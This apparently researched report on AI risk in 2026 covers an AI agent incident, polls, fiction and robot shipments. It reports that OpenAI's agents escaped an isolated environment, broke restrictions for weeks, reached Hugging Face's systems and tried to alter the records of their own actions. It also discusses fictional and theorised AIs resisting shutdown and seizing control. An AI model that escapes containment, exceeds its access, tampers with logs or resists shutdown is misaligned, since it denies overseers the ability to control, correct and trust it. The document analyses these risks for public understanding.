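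California's resolve may also weaken. Trump issued an order in December 2025 to discourage state regulation of AI, and the state benefits financially from the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, which helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. However, OpenAI has asked the state to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

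International bodies can make appeals about AI but have no power to stop anything. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called in September for "cast iron guarantees" on AI. Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (2026) reports that he wants global safeguards, independent checks and agreed limits. His office cannot impose any of them. No one can currently give a guarantee in the strict sense, since OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment that the company had tested. The demand makes more sense as a call to put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that a system is safe before they go on.

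### Recovering

Hugging Face's staff closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. AI tools helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the days they would normally have expected. But the leading commercial models' safety filters blocked their requests because the filters could not tell a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers, and advises others to have such a model ready before an attack.

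Few organisations could follow that example at a weekend's notice. Hugging Face is an AI company with its own computing and security staff, while a small hospital or a town's water utility usually has neither. California has ordered an AI Cyber Defense Program to help protect critical infrastructure and an AI cybersecurity officer for every state agency, according to Crescenta Valley Weekly's *Governor Announces New AI Cyber Defense Program to Protect California’s Critical Infrastructure*. OpenAI's leaders favour this kind of resilience and compare it to seat belts and traffic laws, which made driving safer without stopping people from driving.

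Recovery through the courts is also possible, but slow. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and public nuisance. He calls the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. OpenAI says every major AI laboratory has the same problem, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

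The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If each of the 80 reported losses of control counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If each of the 17,000 logged actions at Hugging Face counted, each would owe over $42 million. The more serious threats to OpenAI are a court order to change how it works and the loss of any profits the court ties to the misconduct.

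### A laboratory that speeds up fivefold

The Hugging Face attack left traces that a victim could find, but a sudden acceleration of AI research might harm nobody for months. Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a Californian company finds its AI research running five times as fast as before because its models now do most of the work. The company would make a year's progress at the old pace in about ten weeks.

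The company's framework would probably contain a threshold for this, and SB 53 requires it to publish the framework. The company would decide whether it had crossed the threshold. Its researchers would know first, probably within weeks. An outside evaluator with good access would probably notice too, because a fivefold speed-up is much easier to see than the doubling METR estimated at Anthropic.

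Without an evaluator, a few officials in California would be the next to find out. According to the text reproduced by CounselStack, SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, by default every three months. Officials may share these summaries only with people who have a specific need to know. The 15-day rule would not apply, because faster research is not an incident. The federal government might not find out at all. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The public would have to rely on a whistleblower, a securities filing or the company choosing to disclose it.

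The chief executive or the board could slow the work at once. Under the Accord, an auditor could urge them to, but would report to the board, not the government. Bonta could go to court, but a judge would want evidence of harm or deception, and speed alone isn't evidence of either. The European Commission could keep the finished model off the European market but could not halt research in California. A president has broad emergency powers, but nobody has tested whether they extend to stopping AI research, and Trump has called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy". The panel's proposed cap on self-improvement is the only power designed for this case, but California would have to enact it first.

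The company would keep working while others found out and responded:

| Step | Time it takes | Progress made meanwhile, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report under the proposed 48-hour rule | 2 days | 10 days |
| Incident report under SB 53 | 15 days | 2.5 months |
| METR's study of Anthropic | 78 days | 13 months |
| Default interval between risk summaries to California | 3 months | 15 months |
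| From OpenAI's disclosure to California's lawsuit | 118 days | 19 months |
| The Super Intelligence Force's first report | 120 days | 20 months |

Some of these steps could go faster in an emergency. METR was studying a complicated question without the pressure of a crisis, and a state can ask a court for an urgent order. But a fivefold speed-up would not look like an emergency until something went wrong, and the two quickest steps in the table would begin only then.

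Recovery would be hardest if the models doing the research turned out to have harmful aims. The company could quarantine them, as OpenAI did with its research model, and go back to an earlier version. But agents at OpenAI had been breaking their restrictions for ten weeks before the company understood the extent of the problem. A company that used to train two models a year would now train one about every five weeks, so after a similar delay the flawed model would have helped build two successors. Staff would have to work out which generation was the last they could trust, partly from records of what the models had done. In July some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter the records of their own actions, though investigators found no case in which the agents had changed the original transcripts.

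## What the public believes

Experts argue about growth rates and dates, but pollsters ask the public simpler questions, such as whether AI could destroy humanity, how fast companies should develop it and whom people trust to control it. Three pollsters asked Americans questions like these in September 2026, soon after Amodei called for a slowdown.

### Three polls in September 2026

Public First, a London research firm, questioned 2,064 American adults online for the news site Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk that it would and 26 percent a moderate one, a total of 63 percent. Common Dreams reported this under the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, although people can think a risk moderate without fearing it. Asked about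 AI development, 48 percent wanted to pause it, 31 percent wanted it to continue and 22 percent did not know. People who voted for Trump in 2024 favoured a pause by 44 to 40 percent, and Harris voters by 58 to 28.

CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted companies to slow development rather than stop it.

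Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026 for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September. Of these, 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned about the possibility that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which add up to the widely reported figure of 73 percent. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting by themselves. Respondents had to pick one, so many of the 52 percent may fear both.

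### Why the percentages differ

Quinnipiac measured concern about a possible event, and someone who puts the chance at 2 percent can still be concerned about it. Public First asked how big the risk was, but offered answers in words instead of numbers. Someone who puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 5 or 10 percent, as many AI researchers do, could call that either moderate or significant. Many of the 63 percent may therefore be no more pessimistic than those researchers, although the 17 percent who thought destruction almost certain are far more pessimistic.

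Fewer people say that extinction is likely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent of the 3,008 registered voters polled by the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June thought AI would probably cause human extinction. The share was lower still when YouGov asked people in several Western countries to choose the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Only 9 to 16 percent included robots or AI, while 53 to 65 percent included nuclear war. These figures may leave out people who think AI is quite dangerous but consider three other causes more likely.

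Questions about the pace of development differ even more. Besides the September polls, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) covers 1,509 adults surveyed that summer. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describes a Fox News poll of registered voters, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

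| Poll | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Support or oppose a pause until there are stronger regulations | 67% support, 16% oppose |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach, or speed to stay ahead of countries like China | 80% careful, 20% speed |
| Politico, September 2026 | A pause to reduce risks, or further development for its benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
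| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The 19-point drop in support for a pause in the table probably reflects the wording of the polls more than a change in opinion, since support is unlikely to have fallen that far during a year of alarming news. Verasight attributed the idea to "some experts", said the pause would end once better rules existed, and gave no reason to oppose it. Politico gave a reason for each side, and its reason for a pause was that AI is already good enough. People who wanted both better AI and better rules had no suitable answer. Quinnipiac let people choose to slow down, and nearly half did.

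The most stable result is that very few people want faster AI development. In July 2023, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) found that only 8 percent wanted to speed AI up. In October 2026, only 8 percent thought development was too slow. The share rises to a fifth in the Fox poll, which linked going faster to beating China.

Poll results also depend on whether people can give a neutral answer. In September, 53 percent told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39 percent see more harm than good for society, but Gallup also let people answer that the harm and good were equal, and 52 percent did.

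A poll's sponsor can also affect its results. In *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, reports that 82 to 86 percent of likely voters agreed with each of three statements about controlling AI. This format probably inflates support, because people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. Still, Quinnipiac, which has no such cause to promote, found 86 percent in favour of independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down.

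### Whether worry has grown

The best way around these problems is to ask the same question for years. Since 2023, YouGov has asked how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April of that year, shortly after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, 46 percent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). By November, it was 43 percent of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36 percent for the same question at the end of 2024, so the worry seems to have faded along with the news about the letter.

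Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI ending humanity grew among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share who were concerned rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals and went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives.

The Pew Research Center asks a broader question, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 percent of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited in June 2026, the same share as in 2023 but well above the 37 percent in 2021. Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows that after 2023 concern rose from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Trump's opposition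 to slowing AI may explain why the parties moved in opposite directions, but neither series records people's reasons.

The share of under-30s who are more concerned than excited about AI also rose, from 31 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2026. Unfamiliarity with AI does not fully explain people's fears. In one YouGov survey, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them.

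General attitudes toward AI changed little over the summer of 2026, despite the Hugging Face attack and the warnings from AI companies' staff. In March, Quinnipiac University found that 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent in April 2025. In September the figure was 53 percent. Fear of extinction may have risen more, but Quinnipiac had not asked its September question about human survival before. In 2023 it asked a different question, whether AI would threaten or help humanity, so the results are not comparable. That year 54 percent said threaten, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023).

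### Extinction, jobs and data centres

In The Argument's poll, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name it, which leaves only about 2 percent who thought so and named it. So roughly 7 percent of people who expect AI to end humanity treat it as a top issue, hardly more than the share of all voters. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see it in their own lives. Some may also have answered without much thought, or feel there is nothing they can do.

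AI appears more important to the public when surveys ask about the future. In another survey, which covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, Public First found that just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration or energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). Both surveys came out before the Hugging Face attack, so the ranking may have changed since.

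Far more people expect AI to cause job losses than extinction. Pew found that 71 percent of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and Gallup found that 79 percent expect this over the next ten. Most people, however, do not expect to lose their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70 percent expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30 percent of workers were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21 percent a year earlier.

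Polls also find strong opposition to data centres, though its size again depends on the answer options. In March, Quinnipiac found 65 percent against an AI data centre in their community and 24 percent in favour. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), based on a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March, reports 49 percent against, 21 percent in favour and 30 percent neutral.

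Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats hostility to data centres and fear of extinction as separate kinds of opposition to the AI industry. Quinnipiac's figures offer only limited support for this distinction. Opponents of data centres cited electricity costs (72 percent), water use (64 percent) and noise (41 percent), but these were the only reasons Quinnipiac read out, so nobody could choose fear of AI itself. Opposition to data centres, whatever its motive, has affected the industry more visibly than fear of extinction has, because a local campaign can get a building project cancelled.

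### Outside the United States

Public First's September poll surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 55 and 65 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Support for a pause ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Americans differed mainly in their certainty, with 17 percent thinking destruction almost certain, compared with an average of 12 percent across the six countries.

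The countries differ more over competition, which matters for any international agreement. In several, most people would accept falling behind in AI if that meant developing it more safely. Nearly half of Trump's voters said the United States should keep its lead even if that meant taking risks.

All six countries are Western, and the review *What does the public think about AI?* cautions against applying findings from North America and Europe to the rest of the world. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows that 59 percent of people surveyed worldwide in 2025 thought AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks, though 52 percent said the products made them nervous. China was among the most optimistic countries, so its leaders may face less public pressure to accept a slowdown than Western leaders do, and no global agreement would work without China.

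### Trust and preparedness

In a September Quinnipiac poll, 3 percent of Americans said they had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21 percent had some, 29 percent not so much and 45 percent none. Gallup similarly found that 27 percent trusted businesses in general a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. This low trust is an argument against relying on voluntary arrangements, as American preparation largely does, because they leave companies to police themselves.

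People want the government to do more but have little confidence in it. In the Annenberg survey, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53 percent of Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. In a Pew Research Center survey of many countries, a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent trusted China.

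These polls show that safety rules would be popular, but not how long the support would last once voters felt the rules' disadvantages. Quinnipiac mentioned one disadvantage, slower AI development, but people who expect AI to do more harm than good may not mind that. Public opinion also cannot settle how likely runaway AI is, or whether a company would notice it in time.

Polls offer a little evidence of how prepared individuals are. After the September warnings, nearly one in four British adults told the polling firm Opinium that they had stopped using AI or were using it less, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. That may be sensible for other reasons, but it offers no protection from a system that escapes a laboratory. Spotting fakes is a more useful skill. In March, 56 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac they were confident that they could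 tell an AI-generated video from a real one, while 28 percent said they had shared a video and later found out that AI had made it. The true share is probably higher, because some people never find out.

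## How stories of AI takeover enter the debate

Most Americans had seen films in which AI turns on people long before pollsters asked them whether it could happen. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a paper on public opinion in eight countries, cites a 2016 CBS survey in which only 19 percent of people had seen none of several AI films, including *The Terminator*. It also cites a survey in which 58 percent of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media.

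Of five famous works, only *The Terminator* clearly has all three parts of the usual AI takeover story, in which a machine becomes conscious, decides that people are a threat, and attacks them with robots.

| Work | The machine | Why it turns on people | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | Artificial workers made of synthetic flesh | They come to see people as useless masters | They revolt and leave one human alive |
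| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | HAL, the computer that runs a spaceship | The crew plan to disconnect it | It kills all but one of them |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | A supercomputer in charge of American nuclear missiles | It concludes that it can prevent war better than people can | It rules by threatening to fire the missiles |
| *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels | Skynet, a military defence system | People try to switch it off | It starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with robots |
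| *The Matrix* (1999) | Machines that have already won a war | The characters do not know who struck first | They keep people in capsules, in a simulated world |

*Meaning Through Fiction* (Appel, Krause and colleagues) notes that the word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a Czech play by Karel Čapek, though the play's robots contain no metal. Stories about metal killers are much older. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) goes back to Talos, a bronze giant in a Greek epic of the third century BC, who patrolled the shores of Crete and threw boulders at invaders. Talos was a guard attacking the people he was supposed to attack, not a rebel.

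### Where the story and the research part ways

In September 2026, the Greek newspaper To Pontiki used *Terminator 2* to explain researchers' warnings about AI. It pointed out that Skynet, the film's AI, attacks because it concludes that people threaten its existence. MIRI expects a superintelligence to resist being switched off for a similar reason. But Skynet acquires a wish to survive when it becomes self-aware, while MIRI argues that a superintelligence would not need such a wish, because a machine that is switched off cannot finish its task, whatever the task is.

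Colossus better illustrates what researchers fear. Its builders wanted it to prevent war, and it does so by taking control of everyone who might start one. This meets the goal they specified but is not what they meant. HAL has a similar problem in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001*, because it was designed to report the truth but is ordered to hide the purpose of the mission.

Bostrom's best-known example is an imagined machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and uses up the world's resources doing it. City AM's *Malevolent superintelligence?* dismisses this as "very early science fiction", straight out of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a poem from 1797 in which an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. The comparison is a good one, but it works against the article, which also says Bostrom believes intelligent machines will be hostile. Neither the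 paperclip machine nor the broom is hostile, and the broom floods the house because it is doing what the apprentice told it to do.

Consciousness matters even less. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Breaks His Silence on the Terminator Style Threats* mentions research on how AI could endanger humanity without being conscious or wanting to dominate anyone, for example if competitive pressure led companies and armies to keep handing decisions to it. In that case, there would be no moment when the machine became conscious. It made no practical difference to Hugging Face's staff in July whether the agents in their systems felt anything.

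Researchers also worry mainly about software. The "powerful AI" in Amodei's January essay has no body but can direct existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer, a frightening prospect that is hard to show on film.

WPS News' *Skynet, Colossus, and the Problem With Science-Fiction Apocalypses* (2026), from a small opinion site, points out that Skynet's nuclear war would destroy the power stations, networks and factories it needs before it had robots to rebuild them. The same objection applies to nonfiction scenarios in which AI kills everyone, since somebody has to keep making chips. The article also gives the best answer to this objection, that an AI might persuade, deceive or coerce people into maintaining it. If so, an AI could take over while still relying on human workers, well before it could do without them. Colossus is again the closer model, because all its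 power comes from weapons that people put under its control and could not take back.

### A picture everyone shares

Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, has been struck by how much the *Terminator* films influence debate on the subject, according to the Estonian defence research centre ICDS (2018). He wonders whether people would fear such weapons if James Cameron had never made the films. Official documents also refer to fiction. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* quotes the researcher Kanta Dihal on a 100-page US Navy report that refers to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which Asimov invented to generate plots.

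Familiar stories make AI risk quicker to explain, but they may give people the wrong idea of it. *A debate moves from fiction to reality* (2025), from the United Nations' information centre for western Europe (UNRIC), opens with Colossus and Skynet and remarks that such scenarios no longer seem so far from reality. It then describes armies using AI to recommend targets, keep databases that link people to armed groups, and guide drones when the enemy is jamming their signals. The main worry about the first two uses is that people will trust the output too much. The Skynet story doesn't illustrate this risk, because Skynet's operators try to shut it down.

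Stories of AI takeover also give opponents an easy way to dismiss warnings about AI. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, followed the campaign to ban autonomous weapons and describes it in *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014). Scientists had been raising the alarm since about 2007, but humanitarian disarmament groups refused to help them, partly because they feared that people would take the issue for science fiction. The campaign did not begin until 2013. At a UN meeting in Geneva the following year, no campaigner mentioned *Terminator* or *RoboCop* on the floor, but supporters of the weapons did, to make the campaign look hysterical. One expert began his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" instead of "demonizing" the weapons.

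By then the campaigners had decided to call the weapons "killer robots" themselves. One veteran of earlier campaigns said that if someone calls you a name, you should wear it as armour. Carpenter relies heavily on what campaigners told her, and they have an interest in appearing sober. But the groups' early refusal is harder to dismiss, since it delayed their cause by several years. In this case, the films seem to have kept serious people quiet more than they frightened the public.

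Saying "that's science fiction" gives no reason to believe or dismiss a prediction. Jules Verne wrote about submarines and space rockets, but his stories were no reason to expect them or rule them out.

### Yudkowsky's case against fictional evidence

In 2007 Yudkowsky complained that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, the first reply was about *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. His answer, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, is still the standard objection to arguing from stories.

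Writers want to entertain, and this biases the stories they tell. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and nothing to replace it. That may be much more likely than a heroic victory over robot soldiers, but hardly anyone would pay to see it. Yudkowsky thinks that knowing about this bias and trying to correct for it would not be enough, because a story has to specify every detail. A forecaster can say that a weapon has a 30 percent chance of being a sword and a 20 percent chance of being a crowbar, but a novelist has to choose one. As with MIRI's chain of likely steps, the whole plot is then much less likely than any one of its details, though every scene seems plausible.

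He also argues that a film lets people skip most of the reasoning. In his usage, one bit of evidence doubles the odds of a claim. Suppose the claim that machines will put people into capsules is so specific that it starts at odds of one to 2^100. Ninety-eight bits of evidence would raise the odds to one to four, and another seven would raise them to 32 to one. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the idea worth discussing. Someone who asks whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped the first 98 bits.

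People who start from these stories ask who will win and who deserves to. They don't ask how many kinds of mind an AI could have, or how far the outcome depends on what its builders do at the start. Yudkowsky noticed that people who would never call *The Terminator* a prophecy still ask, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?", as if the film's events had really happened. He once did the same. In an argument about whether linking brains to computers would make people much smarter, someone cited a weak character from one of Vinge's novels. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending a fictional person's abilities.

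Much of this also counts against careful forecasts written as stories. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario, and readers can easily forget how many of its details have to come true. Critics have accused Yudkowsky himself of using fictional evidence, because he sometimes argues through invented dialogues, in which he decides how good the other side's replies are.

### Fiction as a thought experiment

One reply to Yudkowsky is that people can't reason about things that don't exist yet without making something up. *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a blog post that objects to futurists who dismiss fiction, noted that invented narratives are also central to much of bioethics. The same is true of AI. Good's ultraintelligent machine, Amodei's country of geniuses and the century squeezed into a decade are all inventions, and the debate would be worse without them. Menadue (2017), in *Science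 fiction helps us deal with science fact*, argues that *The Terminator* itself helps the real debate about autonomous weapons.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the same story can be used as a thought experiment or as fictional evidence. In a thought experiment, people change one detail and check whether the conclusion still holds. The plot of The Terminator still works if Skynet is not conscious and only has a task to finish, so consciousness is not essential to it. If nobody gives Skynet control of nuclear missiles, there is no nuclear war unless it gains control of them itself. Used this way, the film becomes an argument about what people should connect to a computer. It doesn't show how likely any of these events are, and Yudkowsky objects to people who think it does.

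Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) turn the idea into an experimental method in *The Science Fiction Science Method*. Experimenters simulate a future technology, randomly assign people to different versions of that future and measure how they behave. Using several versions avoids the single storyline that Yudkowsky complained of. Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge serious doubts about whether such experiments are valid, since people may behave differently when the technology is real, and they think this is why few scientists have tried them.

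### What the studies found

Yudkowsky asked how much a two-hour film could damage someone's judgement, but he didn't measure it. The studies that have tried to measure the effect mostly find less damage than he feared, and sometimes find the opposite.

Some of the best-known research describes the stories without testing their effects. Stephen Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 works, both fiction and non-fiction, for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

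- a much longer life, and the loss of one's identity
- a life free of work, and becoming redundant
- machines that satisfy every desire, and people who no longer need one another
- power over others, and an uprising

People hope that AI will serve them, but each hope has a matching fear, which arises when they imagine losing control of the technology. An AI uprising is only one of these four fears, though it gets most of the attention.

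In December 2018, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* with a Cambridge research centre. According to this review, Western stories mostly feature hyper-aggressive machines like the Terminator, while Japanese ones more often show a friend or a tool, such as the robot cat Doraemon. The review recommends more varied portrayals to secure public confidence in the technology. But its findings are informed opinion from discussions at four workshops in Cambridge and London between May 2017 and May 2018, and they do not show that different stories would produce different attitudes.

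In the survey *Scary Robots*, Cave, Dihal and a colleague asked people in Britain how they felt about eight common stories of what AI will do, which match the four hopes and four fears. Only two, an easier life and a longer one, caused more excitement than concern. The stories may have frightened people, or most of the eight may describe things any sensible person would dislike. An analysis of New York Times articles, which *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* also cites, found that coverage of AI had consistently been more optimistic than pessimistic.

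Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young ran the most direct test, which they describe in an article for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half the sample got the film questions first, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and some questions called the weapons "killer robots". Neither the reminder nor the name made a significant difference. Carpenter had already reported that people who had seen *The Terminator* were no more opposed to the weapons than people who had not. Most opponents gave moral reasons, such as the need for a person to answer for mistakes.

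Young and Carpenter did find one effect among people who had seen a great many science-fiction films. These people were more opposed to the weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they answered the film questions first. Something else about them might explain their opposition, since viewing habits were not assigned at random. The evidence that asking about films first strengthened it is better, because the order of the questions was random, but it comes from a small part of the sample.

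The study is strong evidence against the idea that campaigners frighten the public with a scary name, but weaker evidence against Scharre's suspicion that the films shaped the whole debate. When Carpenter's survey took place in 2013, even people who had never seen *The Terminator* knew roughly what a Terminator was, and no survey can include a comparison group that grew up without the film's influence.

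Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, asked 379 people aged 60 to 86 to name up to three films with a robot in them. Those who named more films were less anxious about robots, and less anxious people were more inclined to use one. Penn State's *Hooray for Hollywood robots* reports that this seemed to hold even for threatening robots, which surprised the researchers. People who remembered humanlike robots, or robots they felt sorry for, were even more positive about robots.

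This is a correlation, and the range is narrow, because everyone named at least one film and nobody could name more than three. People who are comfortable with robots may simply watch more films about them, or remember them better. Still, if robot films frightened their audiences much, we would not expect the people who remembered the most films to be the calmest.

Appel and colleagues come closest to showing cause and effect, though with only 56 students. They assigned 29 to watch *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends his robot carer, and 27 to watch a science-fiction comedy without robots. Students who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what a humanlike service robot might do, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference was nearly as large two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use one. Appel and colleagues stress an indirect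 path, in which students with a clearer idea of the robot tended to feel more connected to it, and those who felt more connected tended to be more willing to use it. They suggest the overall effect was near zero because understanding a machine better can also put people off.

That result fits the rest of the evidence fairly well. A single film can determine what people picture when they hear a word without changing whether they support or oppose what the word refers to. A story's influence on what people picture is also limited. Appel and colleagues describe experiments in which readers used facts from a fantasy story to answer questions about the real world, but did so less than readers who had encountered the same facts in an everyday setting.

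None of these studies measured whether *The Terminator* changes the probability that people give to an AI takeover. A good test could borrow the design of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), an experiment on humanlike wording. The researchers recorded people's views, gave each person a randomly chosen packet of material like what they might find online, and then asked again. Using packets with and without mentions of Skynet, the film's AI, would show whether the reference strengthens or weakens a warning.

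### A question in Moscow

On 9 October 2026 Isabel de Sola Criado, who heads the coordination unit of the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, spoke at the Global Digital Forum in Moscow. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, a partner of the forum, reported that someone asked her whether AI might one day rise up against people as in *The Terminator*. She declined to give an opinion because she is not a scientist, but said that, given the uncertainty, people should be ready and have a plan in case something goes wrong. She added that somewhere there has to be a "red phone" to a person with a button that can stop everything. She called this a metaphor from another age, but said it was what was happening behind the scenes.

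RIA Novosti gave the story two headlines. In the one above the article, the UN called for readiness for a scenario in which AI turns against people. In the one that appears when someone shares the link, the UN called for readiness for the "Terminator" scenario. The newspaper Vzglyad mentioned the film in its headline but kept the question in the text, so a careful reader could see who had brought it up. The Moscow broadcaster 360 left the question out and reported de Sola Criado's opinion as being that humanity must prepare for AI to turn on people as in *The Terminator*, although she had refused to give an opinion and the questioner had raised the film.

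Three days later Kommersant published an interview with her superior, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, who was in Moscow for the same forum. He said he did not think AI could destroy humanity by itself, although people, unfortunately, could. He warned against treating AI as if it had a soul, a conscience or a will of its own, since it is mathematics and software. The two officials hardly disagreed, despite the contrast in the headlines, because a plan for stopping a system that goes wrong is sensible whether or not the system has a will. Gill's reassurance is the weaker of the two statements because it addresses the film's scenario, in which the machine becomes conscious, and an AI that pursues a badly chosen goal can do damage without a soul.

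The headlines left out the useful details, the phone and the button. OpenAI's failure to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face shows why they matter.

In January, Amodei had blamed this kind of confusion partly on the people who give the warnings. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices on AI risk had risen to the top, with "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demands for extreme measures that the evidence did not support. He said this led to a backlash and made the subject a matter of political loyalty. His advice to be sober is good, but the Moscow case shows its limits. De Sola Criado was sober, and editors brought in the film anyway. Similarly, campaigners against autonomous weapons said in their first press release that they were not talking about the Terminator, but newspapers illustrated their work with Terminators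 for years.

Amodei himself uses fiction. The same essay opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says that if she could ask an alien civilisation only one question, she would ask how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. He took his title from her line, but he does not treat the aliens' survival as a reason to expect ours.

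## Robots today and the fear of an uprising

The robots people compare with the Terminator are mostly humanoids, which have a roughly human shape and may act on their own or under a person's control. Companies shipped more than 38,000 of them in the first nine months of 2026, including 16,000 between July and September, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports that Counterpoint had expected just over 50,000 for the whole year. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the total will be about 54,000. Humanoids are still a small share of the world's robots, since factories use about four million industrial robots, mostly arms fixed in one place.

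IDC, a rival firm, counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, while Counterpoint counted 22,000. The totals are uncertain by perhaps a tenth, but both firms found that shipments grew about fourfold or more in a year. According to Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış* (2026), IDC found that Chinese companies made more than 95 percent of the robots and Chinese customers bought 78 percent. The average price fell from $37,000 to $29,600. Figure, the only American company in IDC's top ten, shipped a few dozen.

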